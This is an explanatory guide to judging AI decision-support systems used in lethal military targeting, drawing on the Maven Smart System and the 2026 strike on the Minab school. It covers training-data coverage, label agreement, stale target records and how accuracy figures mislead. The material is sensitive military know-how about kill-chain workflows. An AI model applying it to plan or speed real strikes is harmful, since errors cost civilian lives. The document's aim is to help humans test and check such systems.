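# Trusting AI in lethal targeting: how to judge its data, performance and security

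## What AI does in targeting and what it means to trust it

Targeting is choosing what to attack in war, in what order, and with which weapon. For most of its history, people did all of this work. Analysts studied photographs and intercepted messages, officers ranked their findings, lawyers advised, and a commander approved. Over the past decade, several armed forces have given parts of the work to artificial intelligence. Ukraine uses Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and the United States has the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classes all four as decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack.

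A commander who relies on such software cannot redo its work, because a staff with time to inspect every image would not need the software. The commander therefore has to trust it to some extent, and the difficulty is knowing how much trust is justified. In 2020 Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, who then led the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, asked during an early exercise with AI, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) took up the question for the US Army War College in *Trusting AI*, after watching the corps's exercises for two years.

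### One target, four steps

The US Army divides targeting into four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. A target might be a truck-mounted rocket launcher that an enemy crew has parked beside some farm buildings.

The first step, decide, comes before anyone has seen the launcher. The commander and staff settle which kinds of target matter most, which weapons suit them, and how recent and precise a report must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose they rank rocket launchers near the top. They also set limits. *FM 3-60* (2023), the U.S. Army's targeting manual, divides these into a no-strike list of places and people that law or policy protects, and a restricted list of valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as at night or with a particular weapon. AI has a small part at this stage. A language model, which produces text, can summarise intelligence reports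 or draft a ranking for the staff to correct.

When Pfaff and colleagues wrote, AI was used mostly in the detect step. A drone photographs the farm. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort sensor data into categories, marks a patch of the picture as a rocket launcher and attaches a confidence score. To train it, people outlined and labelled launchers in many images, and an algorithm adjusted the model until its outputs fitted those labels. The result is a statistical link between patterns of pixels and a word, not a concept of a launcher. The link holds only as far as new pictures resemble the training images, and Pfaff and colleagues warn that a model trained on tanks in the desert will probably misread a tank half covered in snow.

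A single image is seldom conclusive, so a data-fusion map shows the detection alongside radar returns, intercepted signals, the positions of friendly troops and older intelligence about the place. It might show, for example, that a radio of the kind launcher crews carry transmitted from the farm an hour ago. Software makes such connections much faster than specialists did by comparing notes. But it can also plot two reports that trace back to the same informant, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

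People then check the target in two ways, which the U.S. Army manual treats separately. In vetting, intelligence staff check whether they have the right information about what the object is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. In validation, staff and legal advisers check whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may shoot. A classifier's label is relevant only to part of vetting.

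In the next step, deliver, software can list the guns and aircraft within reach of the farm and rank them by distance and time. Once a person approves, it can send the order straight to the firing unit's computer.

Autonomous weapon systems would change this step most. Once activated, they can select and engage targets without further human action. Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems that entered service in the 1980s, can already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch them to that setting. A drone built to hunt rocket launchers the same way would run detect and deliver together. The label over the farm would itself trigger the attack, and all the human judgement would lie in the earlier decision to send the drone to that area.

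In the last step, assess, analysts study fresh images to learn whether the strike destroyed the launcher and what else it damaged. Software saves time here too. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. At that speed, a mistaken assessment feeds into the next round of decisions before anyone has had long to examine it.

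The launcher is what the Army calls a dynamic target, one that turns up too late to be included in the plan. A headquarters that analysts have known about for years is a deliberate target. It usually enters the cycle through a target record, a military database entry describing what a place is and why it may be attacked. The main danger with the launcher is that it will be mislabeled, with very little time to catch the error. There is enough time to check the headquarters, but the main danger is that its record has become outdated since it was written.

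### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow Pentagon experiment. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and some footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched at all. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, illustrates the scale with a commercial example. One analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the satellites that the company Maxar had in 2022. Google supplied the first technology but withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

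Maven and the Maven Smart System are easy to confuse. Maven is the programme, which includes classifiers from several companies. The Maven Smart System is the platform that combines the classifiers' detections with other information. An officer who trusts "Maven" is therefore trusting many components from different makers, which may not be equally good.

In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the system now handles about six million pages of text a day and since late 2024 has included a language model that takes questions in ordinary English. The user works from a map, and in live video, yellow boxes mark whatever the classifiers have detected. The user can select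 a box, see which aircraft or guns could strike the object in it, compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In September, he said that satellite images that used to take hours to reach commanders now arrive in minutes with the detections already marked (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Defense One, 2026).

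People still confirm or reject the labels, pick the target, choose among the strike options and approve the attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Maven sends fire orders to artillery only after a human approves them, and they quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the war against Iran, promising that humans will always make the final decision. That promise covers only the final decision. Before a target reaches the approver, software has already determined which imagery people looked at and which options are listed first. The approver can reject what is on the screen but never sees what the classifiers did not flag.

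The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people can do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system. In the corps's exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The gain in labour is striking even if heavily discounted, and some discount is due because an exercise has practice targets, no civilians nearby, and no enemy with a real stake in hiding. The comparison also concerns efficiency, and an efficient cell can still make wrong decisions. Probasco adds that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack a target. If 20 people shared that load and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

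American forces began Operation Epic Fury on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. CSIS credits Maven with helping and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave another part of the explanation two days into the war, when he said the attack was the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the opening rate. That drop is consistent with a force that started with a full list and then had to find new targets. Maven may well have helped to compile the list, but no public account separates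 what its classifiers found from what analysts already had, and none of these totals measures how often its labels were right.

The war did show that the armed forces want it. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### What the law asks of an attacker

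International law places three duties on those who plan and order an attack, whatever the software recommends. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, states them most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object's status depends on its use and circumstances as well as its appearance. A barn can become a military objective if troops fire from it, and a former barracks can stop being one. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

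The rule of **proportionality** prohibits attacking even a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule sets no fixed ratio between the two. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so heavy civilian harm does not by itself prove a breach, and an attack expected to cause excessive harm is still a breach if little harm results.

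Under the rule of precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

In the farm example, the classifier's label is evidence for distinction but not for proportionality, which depends on who is in the farmhouse and how much destroying one launcher is worth that day. The software's reliability is already a legal concern under the requirement to take precautions, because a glance at a yellow box seems unlikely to count as verification unless the commander has reason to think the boxes are usually right in such conditions.

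A 2019 strike in Syria shows the difference between detecting an object and identifying a lawful target. Shabibi (2026) describes it in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. During the American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* notes that the US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People inferred that its passengers were fighters, and nothing public shows whether the detection made them more inclined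 to do so.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Philosophers often reserve the word trust for relations between people, because it seems to involve goodwill and the possibility of betrayal, and software has neither goodwill nor ill will. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, acknowledges this objection and uses a thinner definition, in which trusting an AI system means having certain expectations of how it will perform, without assuming that it has motives. Trust in this sense still involves vulnerability, as it does in most definitions, because a commander who trusts a classifier will act on its mistakes.

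Trust in this sense is a person's attitude toward a system. A system is trustworthy if it actually performs as expected on a given task under given conditions. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well the system performs on the task. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly in open desert and 60 of 100 in snow. A staff that gives every label the same brief look will be roughly calibrated in the desert and reckless in the snow. If it instead re-examines every image from scratch in both places, it will slow its work in the desert for little gain. The right level of trust therefore depends on the task and conditions, because the system's performance varies with both.

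Too much trust in AI targeting can kill the wrong people or waste weapons on nothing. The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Klare cites a Chatham House researcher who fears that human approval could become a formality. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the case critics raise most, the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials thought human error more likely. According to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, had long since become a school. On that account, someone put too much trust in a target record. But a decision-support system takes in thousands of such records and displays them neatly, and its users can't tell how old a record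 is unless someone has designed the display to show it.

The harm from trusting AI too little is easier to overlook because no mistaken strike draws attention to it. If officers disregard a good classifier, footage goes unwatched again, a launcher drives off and fires from somewhere else, and nobody notices the family that a drone filmed walking into a farmhouse. Officers who distrust the classifier may also check everything twice. Pfaff and colleagues point out that staff must find some way to assess the machine's output without repeating the slow human work it was supposed to replace. Relying on people instead does not guarantee safety. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 among the mistakes of human commanders.

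Pfaff and colleagues go further and argue that AI can reduce the risks to the operation, friendly troops and civilians at the same time by making fire faster and more precise. The early record gives little support for the claim about civilians. Shabibi examined Maven's first years in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The analysis also cannot show that the software caused harm, because the number of strikes Maven assisted is still secret. A commander should therefore treat the benefit as something that still has to be demonstrated.

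### Three conditions, and the questions they raise

To justify trust, Pfaff and colleagues say, a system should be effective, predictable and understandable. By effective they mean at least as good as people working without it. They then ask what a military staff must be able to do to know that a system meets these expectations. Trust in soldiers, they say, rests on knowing their abilities, on their understanding of the law, and on being able to hold them to account. Trust in an AI-driven process rests instead on curating the data, assessing and improving performance, and securing the system against outside manipulation.

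An AI system consists of algorithms that operate on data in a particular setting, so trust in the whole depends at least partly on trust in the parts. The conditions on data, performance and security each guard against a failure that the other two would miss. Good test results are weak evidence if the test images have the same gaps as the training images. Clean data and good test results do not protect against an enemy who has since learned which alteration makes the system classify a tank as a truck.

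One can doubt that the list is complete. Balis and O’Neill hold that solving the problems of data and interpretability will never be enough by itself, because trust also depends on how headquarters organise their work and train their commanders. They have a point, and Pfaff and colleagues would concede much of it, since they devote whole chapters to training and ethics. The list has also aged a little. In 2023 the AI in question mostly looked for objects in images. Maven now recommends weapons and drafts courses of action as well, and it is much harder to say what a correct answer would be for a course of action than for a picture of a tank. Still, the three conditions have the great merit that a commander can turn them into questions and put them to a staff or a contractor:

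1. What examples did the model learn from, how closely do they resemble this terrain, season and enemy, and when did someone last check the target records?
2. How often is the system wrong on this task in these conditions, in which direction, and who measured it?
3. How could the enemy deceive the system or tamper with it, and how would anyone here notice?

If a commander gets no answer to one of these questions, the label on the screen for that target is only a lead for analysts to follow up.

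## Checking the data: training images, labels and target records

A decision-support system depends on the training data its makers used to build its classifiers, and on the target records and live feeds it processes once it reaches a headquarters. A gap in the training data causes the same error wherever the missing conditions occur, perhaps throughout a winter campaign. A stale target record usually affects one target, and it does so even if all the software works as designed.

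The two problems also need different fixes. Filling a gap in the training data means finding new images, labelling them and retraining the model, which usually takes weeks and requires a contractor. An analyst can correct a target record in minutes, but only after somebody notices that it is wrong.

### Where training images come from

A force trains its classifiers largely on pictures it already has. These show places its drones have flown and equipment that was easy to photograph, such as its own vehicles on exercise or an enemy's older models on parade. The force is likely to have the fewest pictures of the enemy's newest launcher, which a commander may most want to find.

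The number of images in a collection is a poor measure of its variety. A drone that circles one launcher for ten minutes, filming 30 frames a second, produces 18,000 images of the same vehicle in the same light. A model trained on them may do very well on other frames from that flight but badly on a different launcher. Counting the distinct vehicles, days and places in the collection is more useful.

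Military Times describes a 2021 case in which an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said "we fed it the wrong training data" and that the algorithm was not at fault. One remark about a prototype is weak evidence about the accuracy of current models, but it shows why a commander has to ask about the data separately, since the tool's users would have seen only the 90% confidence rating.

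Camouflage is a common reason a collection of training images doesn't match a battlefield. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because crews hide them. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. A collection full of uncovered vehicles could therefore be suitable for one phase of a war but not the next.

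### Reading a coverage table

A coverage table shows how many examples of each object the training data contains under each set of conditions. The one below uses invented numbers and counts distinct objects rather than images.

| Object | Desert, summer, daylight camera | Desert, summer, thermal camera | Farmland, summer, daylight camera | Farmland, winter, daylight camera | Farmland, winter, thermal camera |
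|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2,400 | 1,100 | 650 | 40 | 0 |
| Rocket launcher | 310 | 120 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Military truck | 3,000 | 1,400 | 900 | 130 | 25 |
| Bus | 60 | 0 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Tractor with trailer | 15 | 0 | 340 | 10 | 0 |

A commander who asked only how many rocket launchers the model had trained on would be told 515, but not that all of them stood in summer landscapes. The training data contains nothing like a launcher parked beside farm buildings in January.

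An empty cell means that the training data gives no reason to expect the label to be right, although some of what the model learned from summer farmland may carry over to winter. The software will still draw a box and attach a confidence score, and unless someone has designed the display to show the difference, that box will look the same as one backed by 2,400 examples. A cell marked "unknown" is worse than a zero, because whoever assembled the images did not record the season or the sensor, and the other counts may be unreliable too.

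The neighbouring cells matter as well. The column for winter farmland by daylight has 130 military trucks and no buses. Every long, boxy vehicle under snow in the training images was either labelled as military or was a tractor with a trailer, so the model will probably label a snow-covered bus as military too. This gap skews the model's errors towards false positives, and a commander can see that from the table before any testing.

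No force can fill every cell of the table. Five kinds of object in four terrains, four seasons and three sensors make 240 cells, so the staff should start with the conditions in which they expect to fight. For a gap that matters, they can collect more images, switch off that label in those conditions, or send every such detection to an analyst as an unconfirmed lead. Collecting more images is best but often impossible before a war, because the staff can't control where or when an enemy's launchers appear. Developers sometimes use computer-generated images instead, which may help, but the table should count them separately because they show what their designers expected a launcher to look like.

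### Why schools and buses need labels

A classifier can return only the categories its makers gave it. If those are tank, launcher and military truck, with everything else treated as background, it has to classify a bus as either background or a military vehicle. With labelled buses in the training images, the training algorithm can adjust the model to distinguish buses from military vehicles. Evaluators also need labelled buses in the test images to calculate how often the model mistakes a bus for a military truck.

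Labelling civilian objects also changes what people see. If a map has boxes around the military vehicles at a farm but none around the family car in the yard, the farm looks emptier than it is. This matters because the rule of proportionality requires the commander to estimate who else is there.

The objection to labelling civilian objects is that they vastly outnumber military ones, and outlining tractors takes time that could be spent on launchers. A force can reasonably start with the objects most easily mistaken for targets, such as buses and pipe-carrying lorries, and with those that the law specially protects, such as ambulances and hospitals.

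Schools are harder to identify from above, because "school" describes how people use a building. A two-storey school may have the same roof as a barracks. The clues are usually in the yard, such as a painted pitch or a separate gate, and a model could learn to detect them and flag the building for someone to check. That person will usually need other information, including the no-strike list, to find out what the building is used for.

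### Checking the labels

People who label training images disagree about what the images show. One may outline a launcher under a tarpaulin that another takes for a lorry, and they may differ on whether a burned-out tank still counts as a tank. Missed objects also harm training, because the algorithm treats an unmarked launcher as an example of background.

The standard check is to have two analysts label the same images without seeing each other's work. Suppose they label 200, with these results:

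| | Second analyst: target | Second analyst: not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: target | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First analyst: not a target | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 images, or 90%. This overstates how reliable their labels are, because most of the images contain no target, and two people who seldom answer "target" will often agree by chance.

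A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each analyst called 15% of the images targets. If both had handed out labels at random at that rate, they would have agreed on "target" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the images and on "not a target" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which makes 74.5% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

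κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the second analyst had marked all 200 images "not a target" without looking at them, the two analysts would still have agreed on 170, or 85%, but kappa would have been zero.

On one common scale, 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. More worryingly, in half of the 40 images where at least one analyst saw a target, the other did not. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 200 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.77.

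One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common targets are in the sample. If the analysts had agreed on 90 targets and 90 non-targets and disagreed on the other 20, with each calling 10 of them targets, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. A contractor can therefore raise kappa by choosing a sample with more targets in it. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct, since two analysts who learned from the same recognition guide may repeat its mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the staff need some images whose correct labels they know, for instance from an exercise in which umpires logged where every vehicle stood.

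The 20 disputed images deserve more attention than the 180 others. A third analyst with better imagery may be able to settle some, and the rest should be labelled "uncertain". If 15 of the 20 show vehicles under nets, the written labelling rules probably need a better paragraph on nets. The disputed images should stay in the collection, because deleting them would leave images that are easier than those the model will face in war, and a model tested on them would look better than it is.

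### Provenance and refreshing

Provenance is the history of an image and its label: who took the picture, when, where and with what sensor, who labelled it, and under which version of the rules. Suppose one labelling team marked mobile cranes as launchers for three months. Good provenance records let the developers find that team's images and every model trained on them, so they don't have to relabel everything or accept an unknown number of wrong labels. The records also help to reveal whether an enemy has deliberately corrupted the data.

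The history should also show whether a person or another model made the label. Labels from a model take little effort to produce, but they pass on its errors. Operators' clicks carry a similar risk. If operators under time pressure accept whatever the screen shows, and developers then use those acceptances as training labels, the next model will learn from labels that reflect automation bias.

Training data also goes out of date as crews change their nets, add cages to their vehicles or receive new launchers. A fixed yearly update will miss much of this, so it makes sense to name events that trigger a review, such as a move to a new theatre, a new sensor or a rise in the share of labels that analysts reject. However, retraining produces a different model, which may do worse at something its predecessor did well, and the old test results do not apply to it.

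### Target records and live feeds

This work on images does not protect against a wrong entry in the target database. The claims in a target record go out of date at different rates. A building stays where it is, but its use can change within a few months. A single "last updated" date can therefore mislead, because someone may have refined the coordinates last month but left the description of the building's use unchanged for ten years. A useful record has a separate date for each claim, with the name of whoever last checked it and the evidence they used.

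Data from live feeds goes out of date within minutes. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in one minute, so a detection only a minute old may already place it on the wrong street. Feeds also contain position errors, which differ across Maven's many sources. When software puts them all on one map, users can't see these differences unless the display shows the time and likely error of each item.

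### The strike on the Minab school

The strike on the Minab school is the best-documented recent case of an outdated target record. On 28 February 2026, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. By 11 March, a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. President Trump has continued to cast doubt on that finding.

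Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had a separate entrance, according to *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The school also had its own website. Pictures taken in December 2025, less than three months before the strike, show dozens of children playing in the yard (*USA se dopustily válečných zločinů a Írán zločinů proti lidskosti, míní OSN*, from the Czech news site Lidovky.cz).

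At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database. The people who developed targets did not know what the analyst had found. The Los Angeles Times describes the note as remarks about modifications to the site, while a US official told the news agency AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about a new wall would have called for a second look, but one identifying a school should have taken the building off the target list.

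The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that MIDB's automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

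The Decoder adds, citing The New York Times, that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the wall and the playground markings had appeared, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. Somebody would also have had to look at it without comparing it with an older image, or without asking what the markings were.

In July, CNN reported that the platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts that old records needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set those alerts aside (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had begun to update it, starting with mobile and higher-threat sites, but had not reached all the fixed sites when the strikes began. That order makes military sense,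 since launchers can move, but it left until last the buildings whose surroundings had had the most time to fill with civilians.

Other checks might have caught the error. Vetting is optional under American doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, The Decoder reports. It remains unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Their review was never mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

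The no-strike list should have protected the school whatever the target record contained, but Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that Hegseth's cuts stopped the office's work on updating it. If a force checks an old target list against an old no-strike list, the check will miss a school that opened after both were last updated.

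Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. The most detailed count, reported by AP, is from the monitoring group Airwars, which identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates a total of 157 to 168. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission put the number at more than 150, about 120 of them children, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). Iranian authorities reported at least 175 dead, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites The New York Times. The highest count is from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). AP, however, reports 168 as the state media's total, including adults. The Airwars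 range deserves the most weight because it is based on victims identified by name.

### What remains unconfirmed

Most of the inside account comes from unnamed officials, and from fewer of them than the amount of coverage suggests. Many outlets reported the ignored alerts, but all relied on CNN's three sources. Counting each article as new evidence would be the same error as plotting one informant's story twice on a fusion map.

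The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, CNN reports, and the command limited access to a handful of officers. Analysts almost always carry out a further intelligence review after a strike like this, but by early July they had not begun one. An American official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. People who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews. In October, The Straits Times reported that officials wanted to wait until after the elections to release the report, while members of Congress were drafting provisions to force its release (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November, after the elections, the causes had still not been published, according to the Russian site 72news.ru, which summarised reporting by The Atlantic (*Хуситы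 атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

In the main official finding since July, the UN mission reported in September that the American failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the other accounts. This need not contradict the stale-record explanation, since a new report could have placed the commander at the base while an old record still listed the school as part of it. But if the report existed, updating the database might not have been enough to prevent the strike.

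The role of AI is the least settled point. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who compile target lists, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But officials involved in the investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that staff had fed the Minab record into Maven with many others, and that it was among the targets recommended for the first day. They said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

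Both accounts can be true. On the available evidence, people created the error and left it in the database, and software then passed it to staff who may have assumed it had been checked. Nobody has published what Maven displayed about the record's age, whether any model raised the school's rank, or whether Maven's users could see the alerts that CNN describes. Without those facts, we can't conclude either that AI caused the strike or that it played no part.

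### Could software have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because the evidence was public and software can read far more of it than an analyst can. An internet search would have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder describes a similar proposal for software to automatically compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Palantir has since built a similar check. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some.

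The argument is persuasive for this case. The wall, the gate and the pitch were all visible from above, and software is good at comparing images taken years apart. The military already had a tool for this. Albergotti writes that reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and usually send the images for automated comparison if something seems odd. The comparison therefore depended on a reviewer becoming suspicious, and a reviewer with only outdated information had little reason to be. Because automated comparison takes less effort than human review, it would make sense to run it on every fixed target first and give reviewers the results.

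However, a cross-check can find only what its sources contain. The Minab school had a website, but a village clinic or a house full of displaced families may have left no trace online, and a search that finds nothing does not show that a building is empty. A language model that summarises an old target record will probably repeat the old description fluently. Automated checks also risk strengthening the reliance on software that did the harm. Central Command's staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch stale records before it could, and now that it catches some, they have more reason to stop checking for themselves. They need to know what share it misses, which testers can measure by planting records known to be wrong.

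The more basic objection is that faster software increases the number of errors people act on before the first correction, even though it doesn't change the error rate of the records. Suppose 2% of the records in a database are wrong in a way that matters. A staff that strikes 50 targets a day will act on about one bad record a day, and the damage report on the first may prompt a search for the rest. A staff that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day will act on about 20 bad records before anyone can learn from the first mistake. At Minab, the first two stages of damage assessment took up to a week. Albergotti thinks automation may prove safer overall but concedes that it could make deadly errors at scale.

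Whether cross-checks outweigh this effect depends on how people use the time saved. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven cut hours of work on the target lists to minutes. Checking 1,000 records by hand at half an hour each would take 500 hours, which a team of 13 analysts could finish in a working week. That is short compared with the months or years of planning that General Caine described, and there would have been time for even two hours per record. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also says the targeting profession withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. Checking the records that software lists as doubtful still requires trained people with enough time.

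### Questions to ask about any data set

The same questions apply to training images and to a target database, but the people who can answer them may work in different organisations.

1. How many distinct objects or places does it contain, as opposed to images or entries?
2. Who collected each item, when, where and with what sensor?
3. Which conditions that this force expects to meet have few examples or none?
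4. Which civilian objects does it include, and how recent is that information?
5. Who assigned the labels or descriptions, how often did two people working separately agree, and what happened to the cases they disputed?
6. When did someone last check what each place is used for, as distinct from editing some other part of its record?
7. Which other databases hold information about the same places, and does a correction in one reach the rest?
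8. What does a user see when an entry is old or disputed, who can override the warning, and where must that person write down the reason?
9. When someone finds an error, how long does the correction take, and which models and target lists have already used the faulty entry?

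## Reading accuracy figures and confidence scores

Good training data makes a classifier more likely to be right, but only a test can show how often it is right. Commanders usually receive the test result as a single percentage, such as "90% accurate". A very useful system and a useless one can both score 90%, because the figure does not show which mistakes the system made or how common targets were in the test.

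Pfaff and colleagues give an example with 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns. A model that labels every vehicle a tank gets 90 of the 100 right, and so does a model that recognises 80 of the tanks and all 10 guns. A staff using the first model would never find a gun, even if guns were at the top of the commander's list.

An accuracy figure also depends on how coarse the categories are. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, described an early case in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, a difference that sometimes came down to three pixels. Microsoft's model could not, and the company cut its categories to two, people and vehicles. Accuracy is much easier to achieve with two categories, but the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, and a box marked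 "person" did not distinguish them. Manson adds that this case does not represent today's algorithms.

### The four counts behind a percentage

A tester who knows which objects are real targets can sort every object into one of four groups. Suppose a drone unit films 10,000 vehicles on roads well behind the front. Only 100 are real targets, and the classifier flags 585.

| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
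|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three measures come straight from the table:

- **Recall** is the share of real targets that the system flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-targets that it flags: 495 / 9,900 = 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged objects that are real targets: 90 / 585 ≈ 15%.

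Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or about 95%. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on these roads. A contractor could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, or as finding 90% of targets with a 5% false positive rate. Yet 85% of the vehicles it flags are mistakes, and an officer who hears "5% false positives" may well think that only 5% of them are.

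Even careful writers mix these measures up. Pfaff and colleagues call a system that finds 9 out of 10 enemy tanks "90 percent accurate", but that figure is its recall, which doesn't show how many lorries the system also labelled as tanks. They do warn against relying on accuracy and recommend precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two. In the launcher example, the F1 score is 26%, a far better warning than the 95% accuracy. But F1 gives a missed launcher the same weight as a wrongly flagged bus, and a commander may have good reason to weigh them differently.

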